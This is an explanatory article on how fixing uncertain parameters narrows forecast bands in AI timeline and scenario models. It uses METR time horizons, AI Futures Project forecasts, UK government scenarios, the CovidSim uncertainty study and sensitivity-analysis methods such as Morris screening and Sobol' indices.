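# How uncertainty in weakly measured parameters widens scenario forecasts for AI

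## What is a scenario model, and when is one of its parameters weakly measured?

A scenario model is a set of equations or rules that turns stated assumptions into a course of future events. Researchers use such models to forecast, for example, when artificial intelligence (AI) systems might take over most of the work of AI research, or how fast an economy might grow afterwards. Many of the assumptions are parameters, which are numbers that the modeller sets by measurement or judgement and the model does not calculate. Some parameters of AI models lack good data, and a forecaster who uses a single value for one of them will usually report a narrower range of futures than the evidence supports.

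### A model with two parameters

The smallest useful example is a single multiplication:

years to the milestone = doublings needed × years per doubling

The quantity that doubles can be the time horizon, a measure introduced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI system should succeed with a given reliability. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a system can run unattended. In March 2026 METR (2026) put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the top-performing model, at 12 hours. Later models have exceeded that figure, but it will do as a starting point. A task of one working month (167 hours) is just under four doublings above it, and a task of one working year (2,000 hours) is a little over seven. A forecaster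 who is unsure which length the milestone requires might allow anything from four to eight doublings. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) cites METR's finding that the time horizon doubles every four to seven months.

Those two spans are the input ranges. Multiplying their midpoints gives 6 × 5.5 = 33 months, but doesn't show how wrong that estimate might be. Monte Carlo simulation estimates this uncertainty. A computer draws a number of doublings at random from its range and a doubling time from the other, multiplies the two, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. If every value within a range is equally likely and the draws are independent, the results run from 16 to 56 months, and 90% of them lie between about 21 and 48 months. This 90% interval is a forecast band, the range that holds a stated share of a model's simulated outcomes.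 Varying a parameter means drawing it afresh for each run, and fixing it means using the same value in every run.

A published model similar to this toy model shows how much the ranges matter. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that does the coding work of the company's best engineer, only much faster and cheaper. Both let the doubling time range from 2.5 to 9 months. Their inputs differed mainly in the time horizon such a system would need, which Lifland put between one month and 1,200 years of human work and Jurkovic between 16 and 4,000 hours. Both arrived at a median of 2027, but Lifland's 80% band stretched to 2039 and Jurkovic's only to 2033. They have since replaced the model, so the forecast is now of historical interest.

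A band covers only what the modeller varies. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends the time-horizon trend to tasks that take a working month or a working year. It resamples the AI models behind the trend 10,000 times and reports the 5th to 95th percentiles. The paper acknowledges that these bands leave out uncertainty about METR's selection of tasks. METR considers that selection the most important source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction. A factor of two is one doubling, so an error of that size at the starting point would move the date in the toy model by four to seven months.

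### Scenarios that carry no probabilities

Many scenario exercises involve no calculation. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, consists of five narratives about the world in 2030, written for officials who want to test their policies against different futures. The office built them from six "critical uncertainties", factors it judged influential and hard to foresee: AI capability, distribution and access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. Each has a scale from 1 to 5, whose ends mark plausible extremes for 2030. The scenario "Slow Burn" scores 1 on capability and 3 on cooperation, while "Take-Off" scores 5 on capability and 1 on cooperation.

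The method dates from an earlier edition, which the office prepared in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. That edition had five uncertainties with two extremes each, giving 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, making it a distinct uncertainty, and rewrote the evidence and narratives.

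The office put the likelihood of each scenario out of scope, and no one estimated it. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes explorative scenarios, which describe what could happen, from predictive ones, which describe what will. The office's scenarios are explorative, so the distance between "Slow Burn" and "Take-Off" is not a forecast band. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 different profiles, and the office chose a handful for contrast and usefulness, not as a sample.

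The two traditions differ more in how they are built than in how they are used. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to treat numerical forecasts, too, as a way of structuring scenarios. They point out that defence planners prepare for grave contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. If anything, that advice makes the width of a forecast band more important, because a planner who prepares for the early end of the band needs that end to be roughly right.

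### Chance, numbers and equations

A simulated date can be wrong for different reasons. *Don't know, can't know* (2011), a paper on risk analysis, distinguishes uncertainty about events, about parameters and about the model itself. In the toy model, an event might be a fire in a chip factory that delays one doubling, which better data on past doublings would not have predicted. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing whether a doubling takes four months or seven, and more data would help with that.

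Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right equations, and in this case about whether the doubling time is constant. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40 to 45% to a path on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a path on which each takes 10% more. If the first doubling takes 5.5 months, eight doublings take 44 months at a constant pace, about 31 months if each is 10% shorter than the last, and about 63 if each is 10% longer. Both altered figures fall outside the 32 to 56 months that eight doublings take at constant paces within the input range. The 63-month figure is also longer than any result the original multiplication can produce, whatever number of doublings is chosen from its range.

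Narrative scenarios also have a structure, though it is harder to spot. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will be used more, and that law, culture or cost could prevent that. Leaving out a factor also limits which scenarios are considered. Nanayakkara and colleagues give the example of researchers who consider deepfakes in elections but forget social media, and therefore cannot imagine scenarios in which deepfakes spread there.

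### How a parameter comes to be weakly measured

A parameter is weakly measured if existing data are compatible with a wide range of values for it. Sometimes this is because the relevant events have not happened yet. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa describes a model of the automation of AI research with eight parameters, and calls the assumptions behind the parameters "basically educated guesses". Kwa wanted to test the model on the years before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI automated very little of the research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model.

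In other cases there are data, but different ways of measuring the same thing disagree. Sometimes the disagreement is mild. METR (2026) estimated its doubling time for the period since 2023 at 165 days with its old collection of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The disagreement is much larger for the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. If it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got 2.58 when they measured the computing input as raw computing power, but −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they measured it as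 the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models.

The 95% ranges around these figures do not overlap, even with the larger standard errors that Whitfill and Wu report (0.66 and 0.42). Someone who saw only one of the two figures would think the parameter was fairly well measured. The choice between them matters a lot because Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion plausible if the parameter is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1. Such an explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with computing hardware and human researchers held constant. The data are also coarse. Based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

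The least obvious difficulty is that data can determine a combination of parameters without determining each parameter. If we know only that a rectangular room has a floor area of 12 square metres, it could measure 3 by 4 metres, 2 by 6, or 1.5 by 8. Measuring the area more precisely will not tell us which. *The underlying connections between identifiability, active subspaces, and parameter space dimension reduction* (2018), a mathematical paper, mentions the simplistic solution of fixing some parameters so that the data determine the rest. If we assume the room is 3 metres wide, we get a length of exactly 4 metres, which looks like a measurement but is only as reliable as the assumed width.

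Models of research have this problem at their core. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, discuss the standard equation, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. When effort and technology grow at steady exponential rates, only the ratio λ/β can be estimated from the data. It equals the growth rate of A divided by that of I. If effort grows by 20% a year and technology by 10%, the ratio is 0.5, and λ = 0.5 with β = 1 fits exactly as well as λ = 0.2 with β = 0.4.

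While steady growth continues, it doesn't matter which pair is right. But if AI systems join the work and research effort jumps tenfold, progress immediately becomes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast with the first pair and 10^0.2, or about 1.6, times as fast with the second. Both pairs give the same eventual gain in technology, but they differ on how soon it arrives, which is what a forecast of dates has to estimate. Tadepalli avoids part of the difficulty by stating the conditions for a software intelligence explosion in ratios that can be estimated from data. These ratios are still not well measured, because one of them depends on the rate at which AI becomes more efficient, and published estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude.

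### Three examples: hard tasks, spillovers and broken agreements

Tail complexity is how much work lies in the hardest tasks, and how hard those tasks are. Measurements of AI mostly cover easier tasks, and results on those are a poor guide to the hardest ones. METR's collection has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR warns on its results page that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. The recorded task lengths are also noisy. METR estimates that only 80% of individual human attempts come within roughly a factor of three of a task's true length.

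With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Claude Opus 4.6 failed a few attempts at tasks under 15 minutes. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the model's estimated 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to flatten to fit the failures. An estimate for hard tasks is a weak basis for extrapolation if it falls when a model does better on easy ones.

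Cross-sector spillover is the effect of progress in one sector on the pace of progress in another. For example, light has become cheaper through work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, much of it done outside the lighting industry. Erdil and colleagues recount that the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light in a study of research productivity, but gave up because they did not know how to assemble a record of all the research that had contributed. Measuring a spillover requires knowing which research efforts to count, and this is seldom clear from the data. Erdil and colleagues found that in many practical cases, no measure of research input fits the record of progress significantly better than the implausible assumption that research effort has no effect.

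Coordination breakdown is the failure of states, companies, safeguards or AI agents to act together as a plan assumes. Past agreements on other technologies are only loosely analogous to AI, and breaches are easy to hide, just as neighbours who agree not to water their gardens during a drought can see each other's front lawns but not what happens behind the house. Even in "Augmented Growth", the most cooperative of the Government Office for Science's five futures, allies share international safety standards but it remains difficult to confirm that countries comply.

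Modellers often handle coordination by making an assumption about it. Lifland and Jurkovic state at the outset that their dates assume no slowdown by governments or by the companies themselves. This makes their forecast conditional, meaning that it holds only if a stated assumption is true. Their bands to 2033 and 2039 cover only the case without a slowdown, and their model includes no estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

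## Why does fixing a parameter usually make a forecast too narrow?

A modeller who fixes an uncertain parameter leaves its contribution out of the forecast band. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability theory, gives the size of the missing part:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|θ)] + Var(E[Y|θ])

Here Y is the outcome, such as the number of years to a milestone, and θ is any uncertain parameter. Var means variance (the average squared distance from the mean), E means average, and the vertical bar means "given". If we sort thousands of simulated runs into groups by their value of θ, outcomes within each group still differ because the other inputs differ. The first term is the average of these within-group variances. The groups also have different average outcomes, and the second term is the variance of those averages.

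A modeller who fixes θ keeps one group and discards the rest. Only one group average remains, so the second term is zero and the forecast shows only the variance inside the chosen group. This variance is less than the total unless the outcomes in that group are unusually spread out.

### The effect on a forecast of doublings

The toy model from the previous section (doublings needed × years per doubling) shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a forecaster is much less sure of the number of doublings than of the doubling time, and describes both with lognormal distributions, so that each is as likely to be more than double its median as less than half of it. For illustration, let the number of doublings have a median of 8 and a log standard deviation of 0.6, which puts about two-thirds of the draws between 4.4 and 14.6. Let the doubling time have a median of 0.5 years and a log standard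 deviation of 0.2, which puts about two-thirds of the draws between 0.41 and 0.61 years.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent inputs add. With the doublings fixed at 8, the log standard deviation of the result is therefore 0.2. With both inputs varied, it is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or about 0.63. To get the 90% band, we divide and multiply the median of 4 years by e^(1.645 × log standard deviation). This factor is 1.39 with the doublings fixed and 2.83 with both inputs varied.

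| | Doublings fixed at 8 | Both inputs varied independently |
|---|---|---|
| 90% band | 2.9 to 5.6 years | 1.4 to 11.3 years |
| Median | 4 years | 4 years |
| Mean | 4.1 years | 4.9 years |
| Chance of less than 2 years | 0.03% | 14% |
| Chance of more than 6 years | 2% | 26% |

A planner who relied on the narrow forecast would put the chance of arrival within two years at 1 in 4,000, when the forecaster's own beliefs imply 1 in 7. Comparing only the medians would not reveal this difference.

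In the terms of the law, the total variance is 11.7 squared years when both inputs vary. Differences between the group averages contribute 10.3, and the average variance within the groups contributes 1.4. Fixing the doublings at 8 leaves a variance of 0.7, which is below even that within-group average. Uncertainty about the pace builds up over the doublings, so the groups with many doublings have a much larger spread in years than the group with 8.

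The mean rises because the distribution, measured in years, is skewed toward longer delays. Half the draws are above 8 doublings and half are below, so the median stays the same. But a draw of 16 is 8 above the median, while an equally likely draw of 4 is only 4 below it. High draws therefore raise the average more than low draws lower it, bringing it to about 9.6 doublings. Multiplying by the average doubling time of 0.51 years gives 4.9 years. A forecaster who replaces an uncertain input with its median can therefore underestimate the expected delay as well as lose most of the spread.

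### When fixing does no harm, or widens the forecast

If a parameter has no influence on the outcome, all the groups look alike, and keeping just one doesn't change the forecast. Many parameters have little influence. METR varied the parameters of its model of AI research automation one at a time, drawing the others at random. The median date of 99% automation changed most with the parameter that sets how quickly returns to software improvement diminish and the one that sets how slowly automation proceeds. The remaining parameters had modest effects, so a modeller could fix one of them at a sensible value with little effect on the forecast. Modellers need a sensitivity analysis to identify such parameters, and its results apply only to the output it examined.

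Fixing a parameter can also make a forecast wider. Let the outcome be Y = θX, where X has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and θ is independent of X and equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. For a given θ, the variance of Y is θ², so it is 0, 1 or 4. The mean of Y is 0 for every θ, so the second term of the law of total variance is zero and the total variance is the average of 0, 1 and 4, or about 1.7. A modeller who fixes θ at 2 gets a variance of 4, more than twice the correct figure. Fixing θ at 1, the middle value, gives a variance of 1, which is too low.

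This exception arises only when the parameter is fixed at a value that makes the outcome unusually uncertain. Modellers generally fix a parameter at a central value, though one who deliberately picks a worst case could run into the problem. In the doublings example, the variance would exceed the 11.7 obtained by varying the number of doublings only if the forecaster fixed that number above 33, and under the assumed distribution the chance of needing that many is below 1%. Such a forecast would also be centred on more than 16 years instead of 4, which would be a more serious error than its excess width.

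The law concerns variance, but a 90% band doesn't always widen or narrow with the variance. Suppose we keep the doublings at 8 but add a 2% chance of a war that halts chip production and delays the milestone by 20 years. The variance rises from 0.7 to about 8.5, but the upper end of the band moves only from 5.6 to 5.8 years, because the war mostly falls in the 5% of outcomes above the band. Leaving the war out of the forecast would therefore barely narrow the band, even though it would remove the worst outcomes.

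### Inputs that rise and fall together

The number of doublings and the doubling time may be correlated, although the calculation so far assumes they are independent. If the tasks researchers use to measure AI are easier for AI systems than real work is, the milestone could be further away than it looks and progress towards it slower. That one mistake would make both inputs too low, creating a positive correlation. The choice of test could also create a negative correlation, because scores on a lenient test double quickly but a system needs more doublings to reach the milestone.

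If the logarithms of the two inputs have correlation ρ, the variance of the result's logarithm is 0.6² + 0.2² + 2ρ × 0.6 × 0.2. With no correlation, the 90% band runs from 1.4 to 11.3 years. At ρ = +0.5 it widens to between 1.2 and 13.1 years. At ρ = −0.5 it narrows to between 1.7 and 9.6 years, because a large number of doublings tends to come with a short doubling time, which partly offsets it. The median is 4 years in every case.

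If the two inputs are negatively correlated, fixing one can widen the forecast. Suppose the correlation is −0.5 and the modeller fixes the doubling time at half a year but still draws the number of doublings from its full distribution. The band is then 1.5 to 10.7 years, compared with 1.7 to 9.6 when both vary. This is consistent with the law of total variance. When the inputs are correlated, knowing the doubling time also tells us something about the number of doublings, which the law's first term takes into account but a modeller who leaves the range of the second input unchanged does not.

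Modellers often ignore correlations between parameters. According to *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment*, most studies of products' environmental impact that include an uncertainty analysis do so, even though correlations can raise or lower the variance of the result. *Sensitivity analysis of high-dimensional models with correlated inputs* (Kardoš, Edeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of energy markets, where the prices of liquid fuels and natural gas account for most of the variance in the total cost of the energy system and are often tightly correlated. An analysis that draws these prices independently will too often pair an expensive fuel with a cheap one, and may therefore underestimate the likelihood of power shortages and high generation costs. A forecast of AI accidents could make the same error if it treats safeguards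 as independent when several of them can fail together.

Varying every parameter therefore does not guarantee the right width. If a modeller draws two positively correlated inputs independently, the forecast can be too narrow when both push the outcome in the same direction and too wide when they push it in opposite directions.

### Conditional bands read as unconditional ones

The narrow band in the doublings example is a valid conditional forecast. If the milestone takes exactly 8 doublings, it has a 90% chance of arriving in 2.9 to 5.6 years. But a reader who ignores that condition will be overconfident, because the chance falls to about 40% once the forecaster's uncertainty about the number of doublings is included.

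Statisticians know this problem from ordinary forecasting. Some models predict one quantity from others, as a shop might predict ice cream sales from the temperature. The standard formulas for prediction intervals treat the future values of those other quantities as known or controllable. If the shop has to forecast the temperature too, these formulas give an interval that Tashman (2018), in *Beware of Standard Prediction Intervals for Causal Models*, calls "erroneously narrow". Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that the most common method calculates an interval conditional on the best-fitting model. These intervals tend to be too narrow, partly because models often predict new data less well than their fit to the old data suggests.

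Forecasters can measure this shortfall when they have many old intervals to compare with what happened. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) cites a 2002 study of exponential smoothing, a family of methods that give recent observations more weight, in which intervals that should have contained 95% of later observations contained between 71% and 87%. The shortfall has other causes besides uncertainty about parameters, since the post also lists random error, the choice of model and the possibility that the historical pattern will not continue as sources of uncertainty. The intervals also came from methods applied to plentiful past data. Nobody can run the same check on forecasts of fully automated AI research, because it has never happened.

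Even AI forecasters can lose track of what their own forecasts assume. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI milestones, had implied in its supplementary materials that it was adjusting for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group acknowledged that it had not thought much about the question and that some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed the opposite. Readers who compared those forecasts could not know whether the differences came from opinions about AI or assumptions about governments.

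The group decided that its forecasts would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which it considered more informative than trying to estimate the likelihood of various slowdowns. That is a reasonable choice, particularly for a government that is deciding whether to slow AI down and needs to know what would happen if it didn't. But each forecast needs to be reported with this assumption. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Someone who thinks a slowdown is fairly likely can accept that forecast and still expect a later date.

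Forecasters can also widen a forecast by hand to allow for what their model holds fixed or leaves out. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Eli Lifland did this for the date when coding is fully automated. He moved the model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data, and raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Newer forecasts have replaced these dates. The adjustment is hard to check because it rests on judgement, but leaving the model's forecast unchanged would have meant judging that the omitted factors did not matter.

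### What happened when researchers varied an epidemic model's inputs

Epidemic models are a useful comparison because governments have acted on their results and real epidemics have since provided data. *Influenza pandemic intervention planning using InfluSim* reports that varying only four parameters within moderate ranges made simulated influenza epidemics highly variable. A larger test used CovidSim, a program from Imperial College London that simulates individual people and their contacts in households, schools, universities and workplaces. The UK government relied partly on CovidSim when it moved towards suppressing COVID-19 in March 2020. The main predictions, in a paper known as Report 9, used a single value for most inputs.

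Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs to the model. Many, such as those for vaccination, had no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, they varied 60 inputs in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that the sampling method identified as influential. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion, treating all values in the range as equally likely and the inputs as independent. For example, the latent period, when a patient is infected but not yet infectious, ranged from 3 to 6 days, and the delay before infected people isolated themselves ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 days.

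Trying just three values of each input in every combination would have taken more than a billion runs. The researchers instead used a method that starts with one value per input and adds more only where they noticeably change the result, so they needed only 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. Both scenarios combined school and university closures, isolation of cases, household quarantine and general social distancing. They differed in how infectious the virus was and in how many new intensive care cases in a week triggered the closures and social distancing, which was more than 60 under stricter control and more than 400 under looser control.

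In the scenario with stricter control, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, and the newer version of CovidSim gave 9,500 with the inputs at their default values. When Edeling and colleagues varied the 19 inputs, the mean was almost double that, and the distribution had a long tail, with unlikely outcomes five to six times the Report 9 figure. Some of the shift in the mean probably comes from input ranges that weren't centered on the defaults. For instance, the default delay before isolation was one day, but the middle of its range was two. With looser control, a single run at default values took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, while some runs with other plausible inputs took under 200.

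To measure how much the model magnified uncertainty, the researchers divided each quantity's standard deviation by its mean, so that quantities with different units could be compared. This ratio averaged 0.195 for the inputs. For predicted deaths, it averaged 0.61 under stricter control, which is 3.13 times the input average, and 0.39 under looser control, which is 1.99 times the input average.

The factor of three compares the output's uncertainty with the average uncertainty of a single input, and 19 inputs varied at once, so it need not mean the model is unstable. Multiplying nine independent inputs, each with a ratio of 0.195, would give a result about 3.2 times as uncertain as any one of them. The factor of three is better evidence that moderate uncertainties in many inputs add up than that CovidSim was unusually sensitive.

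The study also includes a case where fixing was justified. CovidSim uses random numbers to decide who meets and infects whom, and the researchers kept these the same in all their main runs. In a separate test, they varied only the random numbers, and the results spread much less than when they varied the 19 inputs. They caution that chance may matter more for diseases with few cases, such as measles.

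Edeling and Crommelin see the results as a reason to put error bars on model predictions, not as an argument against modelling, since CovidSim had given the government valuable insight into the need to combine several measures. But varying the inputs was not enough here, and neither scenario's distribution captured the UK's recorded deaths well, though the one with looser control and a more infectious virus came closer. Within each scenario, the researchers had fixed the virus's basic reproduction number, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. They also concluded that the epidemic must have begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. And CovidSim did not explicitly represent the spread of the virus in hospitals and care homes, which accounted for a significant share of UK infections, so no choice of values for the 19 inputs could have added it.

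## How can one tell which parameters widen a forecast most?

A parameter widens a forecast only if its value is uncertain and the output responds to it. One can therefore compare parameters by multiplying the effect of a one-unit change in each by its standard deviation. In the doublings example, with a median of 8 doublings at half a year each, one extra doubling adds half a year to the forecast, and the standard deviation is 6.3 doublings, which gives about 3.2 years. An extra year of doubling time adds eight years, but the standard deviation is only about 0.10 years, which gives about 0.8 years. The number of doublings thus widens the forecast more, even though a one-unit change in doubling time has sixteen times the effect.

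If a model adds up independent inputs, each multiplied by a constant aᵢ, then input i contributes exactly aᵢ² × Var(Xᵢ) to the output's variance. Most models are not sums, and for those, sensitivity analysis, the study of how much each input contributes to the variation in a model's output, offers several methods. The ones that need less computation can miss a great deal.

### Changing one input at a time

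The simplest method is to vary one parameter at a time. The modeller sets every parameter to a central value, then moves one to its lowest and highest plausible values, records how the output changes, and resets it before moving to the next. This takes 2k + 1 runs for k parameters, or 17 runs for eight. The result is easy to interpret because only the parameter that moved can have caused the change.

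A local derivative is the same idea with a very small step. It measures the slope of the output at the central point and takes about k + 1 runs. The slope does not account for the input's range, which is why the doubling time looked so important above. In a nonlinear model the slope also varies, so its value at the central point may be a poor guide elsewhere.

Neither method tests what happens when several inputs change at once. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how much this leaves out. Suppose a model has three inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible combinations form a cube. Moving one input at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme. Every tested point lies within the ball that just touches the faces, which fills π/6, or about 52%,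 of the cube. With ten inputs, the share falls to π⁵/(120 × 2¹⁰), or 0.25%. The tests cover even less than these shares, because they lie only on lines through the centre.

The geometry shows how much of the input space goes untested, but it doesn't measure the error in the answer. If the inputs' effects add up, the results at the corners can be predicted from changing each input alone. In the doublings example, the effects multiply. Moving only the number of doublings to its 95th percentile gives 10.7 years, and moving only the doubling time to its 95th percentile gives 5.6 years, but moving both gives 14.9 years.

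One-at-a-time testing is still common. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 papers from 2012 to 2017. These were the twenty most cited papers on models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in each of 19 fields, minus unsuitable ones. In 34% the sensitivity analysis moved one input at a time, in 41% it was "global" (it moved inputs together), and in 25% the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. (The 42% in the published abstract is from a two-way split, 42% to 58%, which the 2017 preprint also gives.) Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, for which one-at-a-time testing is adequate, and 61% used a clearly nonlinear one.

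The sample consists of highly cited papers, and Saltelli and colleagues assume that ordinary practice is no better. They suggest several reasons for the problem, including poor statistical training and models that tend to crash when many inputs change at once. Another reason, particularly important for forecasting, is that varying every input honestly may produce an "inconveniently wide" result, which can tempt a modeller to trim the input ranges until the forecast looks useful.

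### Morris screening

A cheap improvement is to repeat the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. Morris proposed this in 1991, and Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe and refine it. The modeller scales each input to run from 0 to 1, picks a random starting point on a grid and runs the model. One input then moves by a fixed step Δ and stays there while the next one moves, in random order, until every input has moved once. Each move yields an "elementary effect":

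dᵢ = [Y(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, Xₖ) − Y(X₁, …, Xₖ)] / Δ

One such path through a model with k parameters takes k + 1 runs, and modellers typically use 10 to 50 paths. With eight parameters, ten paths take 90 runs.

The average of an input's elementary effects indicates its overall influence. Their standard deviation shows whether that influence varies across the range of input values, either because the model is nonlinear in that input or because the effect depends on other inputs. If raising an input delays a milestone in some runs and hastens it in others, the effects cancel in the average and an important input looks unimportant. Campolongo and colleagues therefore average the absolute values. This loses the direction of the effect, but comparing the two averages recovers it without more model runs.

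Morris screening ranks inputs without measuring their shares of the variance, and with few paths it can misorder inputs of similar influence. In one test, Campolongo and colleagues divided nine inputs into three groups whose influence they could calculate exactly. With ten paths, the method ranked one group last even though it was almost as influential as the top group. The method is better suited to narrowing dozens of parameters to a handful than to ranking that handful.

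### First-order and total indices

Variance-based analysis, also called Sobol' analysis after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divides the output's variance among the inputs. It gives each input two numbers:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y|Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y|X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

Here X₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except Xᵢ. The numerator of the first-order index, Sᵢ, is the second term in the law of total variance. Sᵢ is the expected share of the variance that would vanish if the modeller learned only Xᵢ. The total index, Tᵢ, is the expected share that would remain if the modeller knew every input except Xᵢ. This remaining variance comes from Xᵢ, either alone or through interactions with other inputs. Two inputs interact if changing both has a different effect from the sum of the effects of changing each alone.

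In the doublings example, the number of doublings has a first-order index of 0.88 and the doubling time has one of 0.08. The remaining 0.04 comes from their interaction, since an extra doubling adds more time when doublings are slow. The total indices are 0.92 and 0.12, which sum to more than 1 because both include the interaction. A forecaster who can run only one study should choose its subject by first-order index, which here means studying the number of doublings.

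Calculating these averages directly would require a simulation inside a simulation. The "pick-freeze" method avoids this by freezing some inputs and picking new values for the others. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, set out the procedure, which in outline is:

1. Draw two independent tables of input values, A and B, each with N rows (one per run) and k columns (one per input).
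2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call the result Cᵢ.
3. Run the model on every row of A, B and the k mixed tables, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. Estimate the numerator of Sᵢ as the average of f(B) × [f(Cᵢ) − f(A)], where f is the model's result and the average runs over matching rows.
5. Estimate the numerator of Tᵢ as half the average of [f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]².
6. Divide both by the variance of the results from A.

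Matching rows of B and Cᵢ share only input i, so if their results tend to rise and fall together, that input must be the reason. *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) states that the numerator of Sᵢ equals the covariance of the two results. Matching rows of A and Cᵢ differ only in input i, so any difference between their results is due to it. Statisticians have devised many formulas for step 5. Puy, Becker and colleagues tested eight of them on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020). Jansen's formula, the one given here, was among the most accurate for both ranking inputs and estimating their total indices.

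The main drawback is the number of runs required. With N = 1,000, a model with eight parameters needs 10,000 runs, which is easy for a model of a few equations but hard for a slow simulation. CovidSim, with 19 inputs, would have needed 21,000 runs per scenario, seven times as many as Edeling and colleagues used. Precision also improves slowly. According to *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

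Variance is also an imperfect measure of a forecast band's width. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) describes Sobol' indices as less appropriate for someone interested in a median, a tail or a quantile. The unlikely war in the previous section, which would halt chip production, has a first-order index of 0.92, yet leaving it out barely narrows the 90% band. A forecaster who reports a band should therefore also check how far its ends move when each parameter is fixed.

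### When a parameter may be fixed

Some inputs matter only in combination. On many staircases, a switch at the top and another at the bottom control the same light. If we know the position of only one switch, we can't tell whether the light is on, but flipping either one always changes it.

The mathematical equivalent is Y = X₁ × X₂, where the inputs are independent and both have a mean of zero. For any given X₁, the average of Y is X₁ × E[X₂] = 0, so S₁ = 0. If we know X₂ instead, the remaining variance of Y is X₂² × Var(X₁). Averaged over X₂, this is Var(X₂) × Var(X₁), which is the entire variance of Y, so T₁ = 1. By symmetry, S₂ = 0 and T₂ = 1.

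| Method | Runs with 8 inputs | Result for X₁ in Y = X₁ × X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, from the centre | 17 | 0 |
| Derivative at the centre | 9 | 0 |
| Morris screening, 10 paths | 90 | Average effect near 0, average absolute effect above 0 |
| First-order index, N = 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Total index, N = 1,000 | The same 10,000 | 1 |

A modeller who relied on any of the zeros and fixed X₁ at its mean would get Y = 0 in every run, so the forecast would have no width. The problem can also affect part of a larger model. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, analyse Y = X₁ + X₂ × X₃. If the inputs are independent with means of 0 and variances of 1, X₂ and X₃ each have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 0.5.

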